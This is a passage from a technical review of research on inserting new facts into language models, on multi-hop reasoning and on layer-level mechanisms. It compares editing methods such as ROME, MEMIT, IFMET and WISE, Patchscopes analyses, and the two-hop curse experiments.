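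Fine-tuning on low-salience facts encourages this drop in attention, because the model can reduce its loss by guessing a typical answer for that kind of question, such as "actor" for an occupation. In Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, accuracy was 4 to 7 points higher after fine-tuning on the better-known half of the questions than on the lesser-known half. Training on questions can therefore do harm if the facts are only weakly linked to their subjects, as newly inserted ones often are.

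### Single statements and indirect references

The biographies give a model other attributes to rely on. An inserted sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has no earlier attributes, and it already starts with the subject. If the only obstacle were the text in between, such sentences should work well. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that they do not. (This is a different group from the one that tested Llama on biographies.)

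One experiment used 20 invented countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. One training text stated each fact directly in ten wordings. A second text referred to the facts only indirectly. A typical passage assigns a color to each of four cities, including green for Copperton, and ends by saying that the capital city of Andoria is green. The colors and the other three cities change at random between passages. The second text also contained multiple-choice questions whose answer is a letter.

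After fine-tuning on one text or the other, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion weights scored as follows, without chain of thought:

| Question | Direct statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

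The second question is a weak test of reversal, because some of the direct statements already put the city or animal first. The third has two possible answers, so 65% is not far above chance. The last is a two-hop question in which both facts are new and Copperton is the bridge entity. Even LLaMA 3 with 70 billion weights scored only 35.0% on this last question after training on direct statements, compared with 91.2% after training on indirect references.

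Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to word co-occurrence. A model trained on direct statements learns that "Copperton" tends to appear with "Andoria" and "capital", without learning how the words are related. To test this, they computed two ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{P(\text{another city} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}, \qquad \frac{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

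After direct statements, the first ratio was high but the second was close to 1, so the model favored Copperton just as much after "is not". Qin and colleagues found the same pattern in edited models. After indirect references, both ratios were as expected for a model that knows the fact.

However, "co-occurrence" may not be the best name for the difference. In the indirect text, the other cities change but Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, so the two names still co-occur across the training set. The prediction task may matter more. To predict "green", the model has to work out that the capital is Copperton and then find Copperton's color in the passage. Training therefore rewards using the city as an unstated intermediate step, which two-hop questions also require, while a direct statement rewards only producing a word. If so, indirect references are a form of two-hop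 practice, which makes their success on two-hop questions less surprising.

### Lower layers and middle layers

To find where the two kinds of learning were stored, Zhang and colleagues then restored the original weights one layer at a time, starting once from the first layer and once from the last. With direct statements, the model's ability to answer simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while its weaker ability to answer multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third. With indirect references, both abilities depended on the lowest third. They concluded that the middle layers store co-occurrence and the lower layers store associations that the model can use in reasoning.

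The result fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which early layers collect information about an entity and later ones extract what the prompt needs. But training only the early layers does not by itself make a fact usable. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only the lowest third of layers on direct statements, two-hop accuracy was 40.5%, hardly better than the 38.8% from training every layer. They suggest that the lower layers learned the co-occurrence instead of the fact.

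Another procedure worked better, raising two-hop accuracy to 51.2%, still far below the 92.5% from indirect references. It trains the whole model on direct statements, resets the upper two thirds of the layers to their original weights, and trains again. The proposed explanation is that the model learns co-occurrence quickly, which soon minimises the loss and leaves no pressure to improve the association. Resetting the layers raises the loss again while keeping what the lower layers have learned.

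They also tested real-world facts, using the MQuAKE-T set of recent changes in Wikidata. LLaMA 3 with 8 billion weights correctly answered 61.3% of the multi-hop questions after training on direct statements and 74.6% after training on indirect references. These scores are not comparable with the near-zero scores of ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, because LLaMA 3 is a newer model and probably knew many of the changes already. Before any fine-tuning, it correctly answered 81.3% of the single-fact questions and 27.4% of the multi-hop questions. The 13-point gain from using indirect references is more reliable than the comparison with ROME and MEMIT.

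The invented set has only 20 facts of each kind, and Zhang and colleagues chose the training settings based on performance on the multiple-choice task. To produce their indirect text, a writer must also know which fact to convey. They did not test how to rewrite ordinary documents in this way.

### Which known facts can support new ones

The experiments with biographies and invented capitals suggest that a model can use a fact outside the sentence that stated it when it retrieves the fact early, as part of what it knows about the subject. The researchers taught the models those facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked a related question about facts that pretrained models already hold. They call a fact active if the model can build new knowledge on it, and inert if the model can only recall it.

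Their test turns a known relation into a new one. For example, they replace the continent each place belongs to with a random animal, so that Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra". They then fine-tune the model on sentences framed as part of a novel, in which the emblem of Italy shows the crab. The rule that matches continents to animals is not in the training sentences. If the model then picks the crab for Munich, which was not in the training set, it must have used existing knowledge that links Munich with Italy.

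Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily a simple classifier could recover the original answer from the hidden state at the subject's last token. They reduced each state to 16 numbers, trained a linear probe to predict the continent, and tested it only on subjects left out of its training data. Their measure of linear readability is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

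Across 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights, a relation's readability before training predicted accuracy on held-out subjects afterward. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. How well a model recalled the original facts was a weaker predictor of generalization, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to 0.40 to 0.58 once Mehri and Schütze controlled for readability. When they controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and the frequency of the subjects in pretraining text together, readability still correlated with generalization at 0.70 to 0.82. Using different random animals, or labels from 13 other categories, barely changed the result in the one model where they tried every category.

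The models' mistakes also resembled the probe's. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal, the continent corresponding to that animal was among the probe's top three answers for that place in 21.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled among subjects. It was among the original model's top three answers in 11.5% of cases, compared with 7.3% after shuffling, and most errors matched neither.

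The high correlation is partly built into the design. Because each continent becomes exactly one animal, the probe and the fine-tuned model have to sort the same places into the same groups, and they learn from the same subjects. The result could mean that fine-tuning behaves much like a linear classifier on top of the model's existing representations. This would still explain why a fact the model can recite may not help it learn a new one. The study is also correlational, since Mehri and Schütze did not make a relation more readable and check whether generalization improved.

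The study is relevant to inserted facts mainly because of the older knowledge they have to connect with. To infer something new about the Eiffel Tower from an inserted fact that it is in Rome, a model may need its facts about Rome to be in a readable form. Mehri and Schütze did not test whether a newly inserted fact becomes readable, and the biography results come mostly from small models trained from scratch, where text about each person was a regular part of the training data.

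A link to the name is also not enough. ROME and AlphaEdit create one by design, but in Shi's tests, models edited with AlphaEdit rarely answered questions that did not name the edited subject. The question about the animal of Andoria's capital likewise leaves out Copperton, the subject of the fact that gives the answer. Training on direct statements mostly failed there too, and results improved with practice in using the city as an intermediate step.

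## Which layers hold the edit, and which layers need it

To answer the question about the animal of Andoria's capital, a model has to identify the capital as Copperton before it can look up the city's animal. Several groups have traced which layers an unedited model uses to answer such questions and compared them with the layers that editing methods change.

### An unedited model and a two-hop question

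In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" through six LLaMA and Pythia models. Here the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They generated 82,020 questions from Wikidata and dropped those that a model could answer with part of the question missing. A model that continues "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", for example, is probably relying on an association between the song and her name. Among the remaining questions, they compared those a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could state both facts separately.

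The experimenters used Patchscopes, a method that makes the model describe a hidden state in words, to find out which entity the state represents. They give the model a short prompt that lists entities with descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with the placeholder "x". They then replace the hidden state of "x" with the one under study and read the continuation. If it describes John Lennon, they count the state as representing him. Patchscopes can detect an entity in early layers where the logit lens does not yet rank its name highly.

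The bridge entity was readable at the token "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions. It first appeared there at layer 5 to 9 on average in the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers. The answer was readable at the last token, "is", in 71% to 86% of cases, and first appeared at layer 13 to 17 on average. In between, information passed from "Imagine" to the last token, mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues detected this transfer in 78% to 97% of cases with at least one of three tests. In one test, they blocked the last token's attention to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed.

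The model identifies John Lennon only after several layers have processed "Imagine", so it has to look up his wife in later layers. Biran and colleagues suggest that many two-hop questions fail because those later layers don't hold the second fact.

On this account, the bridge entity should appear at a later layer when the model gets the question wrong. It did in four of the six models, but the largest gap was three layers (layer 11.9 instead of 8.9 in LLaMA 3 8B). In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier.

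### Feeding a late state back into an early layer

A stronger test is back-patching. Biran and colleagues ran a question once and recorded the hidden state of one token at a source layer $\ell_s$. They then ran the same question again and put that state in the same position at an earlier target layer $\ell_t$:

$$h_i^{(\ell_t)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell_s)}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

The rest of the computation continued as usual. If the late state already represents John Lennon, the early layers could now retrieve facts about him that the late layers may lack.

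Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions at "Imagine" and for 36% to 62% at the last token, depending on the model. Patches at the last token worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

Biran and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a model with 32 layers offers 496 pairs, so 66% is not an accuracy that anyone could obtain by using the method. They acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions unless someone finds a way to choose the layers in advance. Measuring how much of the recovery comes from the number of attempts alone would also require a comparison with the same number of arbitrary changes to the hidden state.

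A successful patch doesn't identify the cause of the original failure either, because it gives the state access to the knowledge in the early layers but also adds layers of processing and may strengthen a faint signal. For at least a third of the failed questions in every model, no patch at "Imagine" worked.

In *CaKE*, Yao and colleagues studied instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first confirmed that the state at the last token affects the answer. For example, when a question asked for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the representation of France at that token with one of China and checked whether the model answered "Renminbi". These substitutions changed the answer as intended in 85% of cases for LLaMA 3 and 97% for Qwen2.5.

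They then split the failed questions into two groups. In one group, the model could use the same second fact when a different question led to the bridge entity. The bridge entity reached the last token in 60% to 64% of these cases, but the right answer was readable there in only 23% to 39%. Back-patching helped this group most, and Yao and colleagues interpret the problem as a weak signal. In the other group, the model failed to use the second fact whichever question led to the bridge entity, which reached the last token in only 18% to 19% of cases. Copying the state from the end of the first-hop phrase to the last token usually worked better for this group. Some failures therefore seem to happen because the bridge entity never reaches the last token, rather than because it arrives too late.

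### The same fact as a direct answer and as a second step

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from both Zhang teams in the previous section, applied this reasoning to edits in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. They gave GPT-J two-hop questions from MQuAKE and used the logit lens to read the last token. The signal for the bridge entity peaked at layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the answer peaked at layers 21 to 24. When the question named the bridge entity directly, no such peak came before the answer.

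One test of whether the signal matters altered the hidden state so that the logit lens gave the bridge entity's name the lowest score in the vocabulary, while leaving other words alone. At layers 17 to 19, this lowered the probability of the right answer, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect. A similar change to the output of individual MLP layers had its effect at layers 17 to 21. This second result is less direct because it measures how strongly the layer's own output favored the answer, not the model's final output.

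Researchers concluded that GPT-J looks up a fact in shallow MLP layers, at the subject's token, when the prompt names the subject. When the subject is implicit, it looks up the same fact in deeper MLP layers, at the last token. If so, an editor that changes only the shallow layers would not affect the second lookup.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited fact is the first step in completing "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" and the second step in completing "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". They collected a set of MQuAKE questions for each position and edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with PMET, a method based on MEMIT. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where the correct answer is the old one for the unedited model and the new one for the edited model.

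| Prompt and model | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Question, unedited | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| Question, edited | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| Sentence to complete, unedited | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Sentence to complete, edited | 43.4 | 4.6 |

The split resembles the one Shi found with AlphaEdit in newer models. Here GPT-J used an edited fact as a first step even more reliably than an original one, so the edited fact was usable, but only when the prompt named its subject.

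The wrong answers also suggest that the edit never took effect in the second position. On the full 3,000-case set, the model gave the old answer to 44.3% of the questions with edits at the end of the chain before the shallow edit, and to 41.9% after it.

### Adding a deeper edit

Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, adds a second round of editing. For each edited fact, it finds another fact that leads to the subject, such as that Barcelona is in Spain, and chains the two into a prompt. It then computes values that make the model complete this two-hop prompt with "Hartford" and writes them into layers 16 to 20. Unlike ROME, which takes its keys from the subject's own name, IFMET takes them from the last token of the prompt, where the model's state reflects Spain as inferred from Barcelona.

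Without chain of thought, accuracy on MQuAKE rose from 11.2% with the shallow edit alone to 23.0% with both edits. Most of the gain came from chains with edited facts at the end, where accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. Accuracy rose from 12.1% to 20.2% when the edited facts were at the start, and fell slightly, from 16.1% to 15.3%, when they were strictly in the middle.

The layer explanation doesn't easily account for the middle group, because those facts are implicit steps too. The group has only 390 questions, but there is a plausible reason for its result. The second round trains the model to produce "Hartford" as the last word of an answer. A fact in the middle of a chain has to supply Hartford as the starting point for another lookup, which the two-hop prompt doesn't train.

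Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested it on a smaller set of questions to see which parts mattered. Direct recall here means that the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one after the edited prompt.

| Edits to GPT-J | Multi-hop accuracy | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow layers only | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| Shallow, then deep layers with a two-hop prompt (IFMET) | 28.4% | 99.6% |
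| Shallow, then deep layers with the ordinary prompt | 17.7% | 100% |
| Shallow, then shallow layers again with a two-hop prompt | 15.1% | 99.6% |
| Deep layers only, with a two-hop prompt | 23.1% | 66.6% |

Accuracy rose substantially only when the editor combined deep layers with a two-hop prompt. The same prompt did nothing in the shallow layers, which is good evidence that depth matters. But the method also edits with the same kind of question as the test, using relations from MQuAKE itself, and the answer to each of these questions is the inserted object. Accuracy was 26.9% when LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights supplied the leading facts from its own knowledge, close to the 28.4% with facts from Wikidata, so the gain does not depend on a carefully chosen database.

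The deeper edit moderately reduced the share of neighboring facts that GPT-J kept, from 78.6% to 69.9%. The gain also held up in tests by a separate group, Yao and colleagues, who wrote their own version of IFMET because no public code was available. On MQuAKE's counterfactual cases, their version scored 23.2% with LLaMA 3 and 25.7% with Qwen2.5, compared with 11.5% and 11.1% for MEMIT.

### Editors at opposite ends of the network

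If the layer explanation is right, editors that write to late layers should do better when the edited fact is the second hop than when it is the first. When it is the first, the model needs the new fact early and will already have continued with the old one by the time it reaches the edit.

*CaKE* tests this by comparing ROME, applied to the fifth layer, with WISE. WISE leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a modified copy of a late MLP layer, which the model uses only when an input activates it strongly enough. After a MEMIT edit that makes Korean the official language of Japan, "Korean" rises gradually in the model's ranking of possible words through the middle and later layers. After a WISE edit, it jumps toward the top at layer 29.

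Yao and colleagues describe both kinds of editor as gates that open only if the state reaching the edited layer resembles the subject. The table shows the percentage of two-hop questions that the edited models answered correctly.

| Editor | Model | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, early layer | LLaMA 3 | 16.7 | 7.8 |
| ROME, early layer | Qwen2.5 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
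| WISE, late layer | LLaMA 3 | 49.9 | 67.4 |
| WISE, late layer | Qwen2.5 | 8.3 | 33.6 |

All four differences are in the predicted direction, but their sizes are harder to explain. ROME's gap for Qwen2.5 is only about two points. With LLaMA 3, WISE answered half of the first-hop questions correctly, three times as many as ROME, even though it wrote the fact in a layer far too late for a strict sequence of lookups to use. The layer of the edit evidently influences the result but does not fully determine it. WISE's advantage on second-hop edits is also hard to interpret because, as usual, the inserted object is the final answer to those questions.

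### One method at several depths

ROME and WISE differ in more than the layers they edit, so it helps to vary depth within a single method. He and colleagues, who scored first-hop and second-hop edits separately, also applied ROME to GPT-J at layers 5 to 20. The last column gives accuracy on a rephrased direct question about the fact edited in the second hop.

| Edited layer | Two-hop accuracy, first-hop edit | Two-hop accuracy, second-hop edit | Direct question, second-hop edit |
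|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 72.1% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 28.1% |

Editing at a later layer makes the edited fact less useful as the first hop of a two-hop question and more useful as the second. But even at layer 20, the second-hop score is only 10%, partly because late edits carry over poorly to new wording. For second-hop edits, the ratio of two-hop accuracy to direct accuracy rises from about 5% at layer 5 to about 36% at layer 20, so editing at a later layer helps more than the raw scores suggest.

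He et al. attribute the loss on rephrased questions to ROME's key. They compared GPT-J's keys for the same subject in an original and a rephrased prompt, and found that the cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Early in the network, the state at a subject's name depends mostly on the name, while later it also depends on the surrounding sentence. By the formula in the section on ROME, a key that matches the edited one less closely receives a smaller share of the change.

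An editor that writes only one copy of a fact must therefore put it either in an early layer, where it is easy to trigger by name, or in a late one, where it is available after the network has identified a bridge entity. He and colleagues instead wrote the fact into as many as six layers. This raised second-hop accuracy to 39.8% but made GPT-J much more likely to produce the new object for neighboring subjects. They computed each ROME edit separately on the original model and then installed them all together, whereas MEMIT divides a single change among its layers.

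Installing several full-strength edits produced a signal that crowded out other information. GPT-J's text became much more repetitive, and its fluency score (an entropy measure of word sequences) fell from 620.9 after one edit to 289.8 after six. When the edited fact was the first hop, the model also tended to stop at the bridge, answering "Rome" when asked about the river that runs through the Eiffel Tower's city. To measure this, He and colleagues counted the questions that the model would have answered correctly with the inserted object removed from its output. The inserted object displaced the right answer in 3.2% of these questions for the unedited model, 29.8% after one edit at layer 5, and 55.8% after six edits.

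The old answer was still among the edited model's ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases, which supports Hase, Bansal and colleagues' suggestion that an edit overrides the original fact without erasing it.

The trade-off was smaller with fewer copies of the edit. Editing layers 5, 10 and 20 kept first-hop accuracy at 27.9% and raised second-hop accuracy to 12.5%, but the old object remained more probable on only 50.8% of prompts about neighboring subjects, down from 76.3%. IFMET lost about 9 points on a similar measure while making a much larger gain for facts at the end of a chain. IFMET takes its late key from a two-hop prompt, while He and colleagues took theirs from the subject's name. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, but it suggests that how an editor computes a late key matters as much as having a late copy.

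### Does the bridge have to come first?

All of these explanations assume that the model works through a chain in order, from lower layers to higher ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, argue that this assumption comes from studying only two-hop questions. They ran Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using MQuAKE questions of two, three and four hops, and analyzed those for which a model knew each fact and gave the right final answer.

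On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was readable at the subject's token only from layer 5.6. At the last token, the order was reversed: the first, second and third bridge entities became readable at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and find that it is more common with more hops.

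They propose that the early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, including some from far along the chain, and that attention in later layers selects among them. The wording near the end of a question can trigger recall of the answer before the model has computed the intermediate steps. For example, a question that ends by asking for a continent has few possible answers, so even the hidden state in an early layer could contain a good guess. Liu and colleagues compare this signal to human intuition.

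To check whether the signal affects the answer, they ran the model on the normal question and replaced one state with the matching state from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, damaging shallow states at the last tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than damaging them at the subject. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject, so the stronger model may depend less on such guesses.

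The evidence for inversion has limits. In GPT-J's four-hop questions, the answer first appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4, though that group contains only 42 questions. The measure records the earliest layer where an entity can be read, so a few accidental readings can shift it. Liu and colleagues also note that Patchscopes output from shallow layers is noisy. They still found the inversion in Llama 3's four-hop questions after filtering the output in two ways.

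They found no inversion in two-hop questions, the kind most of the editing studies use. Three studies have applied Patchscopes to two-hop questions that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights answered correctly. The table gives the average layer, out of 32, at which each entity first became readable.

| Study | Bridge, at the end of the first-hop phrase | Bridge, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
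|---|---|---|---|
| Biran and colleagues | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| *CaKE* | 6.3 | 13.2 | 18.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 |

In all three, the bridge entity appears first at the phrase that describes it, and the answer appears several layers later. At the last token, however, the answer appears slightly before the bridge entity in two of the three, so a model may not need to rebuild John Lennon at "is" before producing Yoko Ono. Each average covers only the cases where Patchscopes found that entity, so the columns do not cover exactly the same questions.

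Early recall might also explain why edited models keep giving old answers. If the question's wording alone suggests an answer, that guess comes from the original training text, and editing a fact in the middle of the chain doesn't change it. This is an extrapolation, because Liu and colleagues studied only unedited models. They do suggest that editing methods should compute keys from more than the subject's name and account for knowledge stored in attention layers, which most methods don't modify.

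### Circuits instead of layers

A layer contains many attention heads and a large MLP, and a given fact may use only some of them. A knowledge circuit is the set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce a model's answer about a fact. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on such circuits by Yao and colleagues, which found that models could still answer some multi-hop questions after the first-hop knowledge was removed. This result fits Liu and colleagues' objection.

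Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, compared the circuits for direct and two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They gave the model a two-hop question and a corrupted version with a different subject, such as Lionel Messi in place of the football coach Fernando Santos. They then estimated how much each connection $e$ contributes to the answer:

$$\phi(e) \approx (a_e - b_e)\cdot\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_m}{m}$$

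Here $a_e$ is the signal the connection carries for the original question, and $b_e$ is its signal for the corrupted one. The method moves the input from the corrupted version to the original in $m$ equal steps, and $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to the connection's signal after step $k$. A connection scores highly if its signal differs between the two questions and the answer is sensitive to that difference. Zhao and colleagues kept the highest-scoring connections as the circuit, 4,000 of them in GPT-2 Large.

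Over 100 two-hop questions, the important components fell into three bands: MLP layers 0 to 10, MLP layers around 17 to 22, and both MLPs and attention heads in layers 29 to 35. One example compared a question about the language of the company that developed the game *Crysis 2* with a question that named the company, Crytek (the bridge entity). The components that only the two-hop question used were mostly in the middle and later layers. Attention heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to come before those that mainly affected the answer, though many heads affected both.

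The editing method MCircKE trains LoRA corrections only on the parts of the network that belong to the circuit. After MCircKE edits, GPT-J answered 59.3% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.8% after unrestricted LoRA and 56.3% after the method from *CaKE*, which trains on tasks that use the new fact. The advantage over *CaKE* was larger in GPT-2 Large, at 50.4% against 35.0%.

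These scores depend on the editor knowing in advance what sort of question the new fact will have to support, because Zhao and colleagues found the circuit by chaining each case's original facts into a multi-hop prompt. Someone who inserts a fact about the Eiffel Tower usually can't know whether a later question will concern a river, a currency or an architect.

The layer studies and the circuit study both found that a two-hop question depends on MLP layers around the middle of the network or somewhat later, and that a direct question about the same fact hardly uses these layers. They are layers 17 to 21 of 28 in GPT-J and layers 17 to 22 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. Storing a fact in those layers may still not make it usable. An experiment described in the next section trained two new facts into layers in the right order, but the model failed to combine them.

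## Two fictional facts taught separately

Most of the questions in the editing studies join one new fact to one that the model already knew. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on two new facts, each in separate documents. The models stated each fact almost perfectly and could generally combine the two if they wrote out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. Other researchers call this failure the two-hop curse, after the paper's original title.

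### Invented couples and birthplaces

A model that answers a two-hop question about real people may have read the answer in its training text. Balesni and colleagues ruled this out by inventing 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born, so Hay is the bridge entity.

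They split the triplets into two groups and wrote 30 wordings of every question, which gave 68,580 pairs of question and answer for training.

| Triplets | Questions about one fact | Two-hop questions with chain of thought | Two-hop questions, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 | Training | Test | Test |

The first group gives a model practice at the task, so a failure on the other 243 triplets is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the question. The model also can't answer those 243 from memory, because the training data contain no compound facts about the people in them.

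The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. At test time, every prompt contained 20 worked examples, and the two open models could choose only among valid answers. All four models still scored at chance without chain of thought.

Accuracy might miss a faint association between Russ and Showing, so Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss on the right answers with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. The loss on the right answers would be lower if a model had linked Russ to Showing even slightly, but in Llama and Qwen the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. Berglund and colleagues likewise found no signal when they compared probabilities for reversed facts.

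Some features of the design may have made the task harder than it would be with ordinary facts. The researchers used common English words such as Hay, Showing, Walking and Nobody as names so that each name would be a single token. The token "Hay" already had a meaning, and the model had to learn from a few dozen sentences that it was also the name of somebody's spouse. Each bridge entity also appeared in only two single facts and at most one two-hop fact. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may put too little pressure on a model to learn a general procedure, since it can memorize the 450 compound answers instead.

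The near-perfect recall is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the recall test reused the training questions. The answers with chain of thought are better evidence that the models had learned the facts and not just the sentences.

### Storing the facts in the right order

One explanation from the previous section is that the network may store the second fact in layers it has already passed when it identifies the bridge. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation here. If each fact ended up at a random depth, the two would be in the right order about half the time, so two-hop accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts in more than one place.

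They also tested the explanation directly by controlling which layers of Llama 3 could learn each kind of fact:

1. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, such as who Russ's spouse is.
2. They trained only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, such as where Hay was born.
3. They trained all the layers on the two-hop questions for the 450 practice triplets.

They went through the whole sequence twice, because a model trained on one kind of example at a time tends to forget the others. For comparison, they ran the same three stages with every layer free to change, to measure how much harm the staging does by itself.

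Staging lowered accuracy on single facts and on two-hop questions with chain of thought, though both remained above zero. Restricting the layers slightly reduced the loss on answer-only questions, but the loss stayed close to chance, so having the facts in the right order was not enough.

This is a strong test of the order of storage, but the later layers' input still differs between training and testing. Layers 12 to 24 learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained the word "Hay", so they learned to respond to whatever state that token has after twelve layers. In the two-hop question, they receive a state that the network has built from "Russ's spouse". The lookup is at the right depth, but nothing in the training made the two states similar. The third stage could also have shifted facts stored by the first two, because it trained the whole network.

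### Training the hidden state to name the bridge

In ordinary training, the loss for a two-hop question depends only on the final answer. A model that memorizes "Showing" for a question about Russ gets the same credit as one that first works out that the spouse is Hay. Balesni and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss that rewards the intermediate step:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + c\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

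$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual language-modeling loss and $c$ sets the weight of the new term. The new term applies to one hidden state, $h$, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, after layer 10 of Llama 3's 32 layers. They tried two versions:

- **Logit lens.** They applied the logit lens to $h$ and penalized the model if the bridge entity's name had a low probability.
- **Embed lens.** They rewarded similarity between $h$ and the vector with which the network represents the name as an input token, so that $L_{\text{aux}} = -\cos(W_E e_2, h)$. Here $W_E e_2$ is the input vector for the bridge entity $e_2$.

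Neither version raised two-hop accuracy without chain of thought. The extra loss fell to zero on the practice triplets but stayed near chance on the test triplets. For the logit lens, the loss on the test triplets was around 10, which means the right name had a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at that layer.

The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about whether a hidden state that names the bridge would help. The models learned to produce such a state only for couples whose two-hop questions were in the training data, so it never formed on the test questions. The researchers also acknowledge that their extra loss rewards identifying Hay but not using Hay to look up a city. A more complete objective would measure how much the final answer depends on the bridge state, but they considered this too hard to implement on several processors at once.

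### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Three changes to the set-up brought accuracy above chance. In the first, Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a couple in the same training document, with Russ's marriage before Hay's birthplace. They kept this order because of the reversal curse, and changed nothing else.

The model's success when both facts share a document may not involve any reasoning. "Russ" appears before "Showing" in the document, so training raises the probability of "Showing" given "Russ". The model can learn this link directly, without using Hay. When the facts are in separate documents, no training step connects the two words. Balesni and colleagues suggested that the direct link might explain the difference, but did not test it.

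Text between the two facts weakens the effect. A sentence or two about Russ's height and the couple's climbing trips made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the loss was still lower than for random answers. Related facts in ordinary documents may be much further apart than this, so a model that has read both in one article may still not connect them.

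For the second change, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, together with those of ten other couples in random order. Llama 3 again did better than chance. The network can then read both facts instead of retrieving them, but the task is still not always easy. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. They trained a three-layer transformer on a similar task, and it also guessed for a long time before its accuracy jumped to 100%.

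### One invented fact and one real fact

The third change is the most informative because the two facts still come from separate sources. Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 sets of about 20 statements linking invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 on these statements only. The test questions asked about the real thing without naming it, for example who created Nadia's favorite programming language. The model could have learned only from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala.

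The models recalled more than 99% of the new facts and answered about 65% of the direct questions about the real things. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without chain of thought. Models can't be expected to combine facts they don't know, so 65% is a more suitable ceiling than 100%, and the models reached a little under a third of it. Shi's method, described in a later section, raised the score on the same kind of questions to 49%.

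A model could get some of these questions right by guessing a common answer, but such guesses would do equally well on shuffled answers, and the loss on the real answers was far lower. The model may also have guessed some countries of birth from people's names, if the data pair the two predictably. The paper gives Finland as an example of a country of birth and Nadia Hassan-Virtanen as an example of a person, and Virtanen is a Finnish surname. This could affect only a few of the 17 sets, which also cover subjects such as programming languages, and accuracy varied a great deal between categories.

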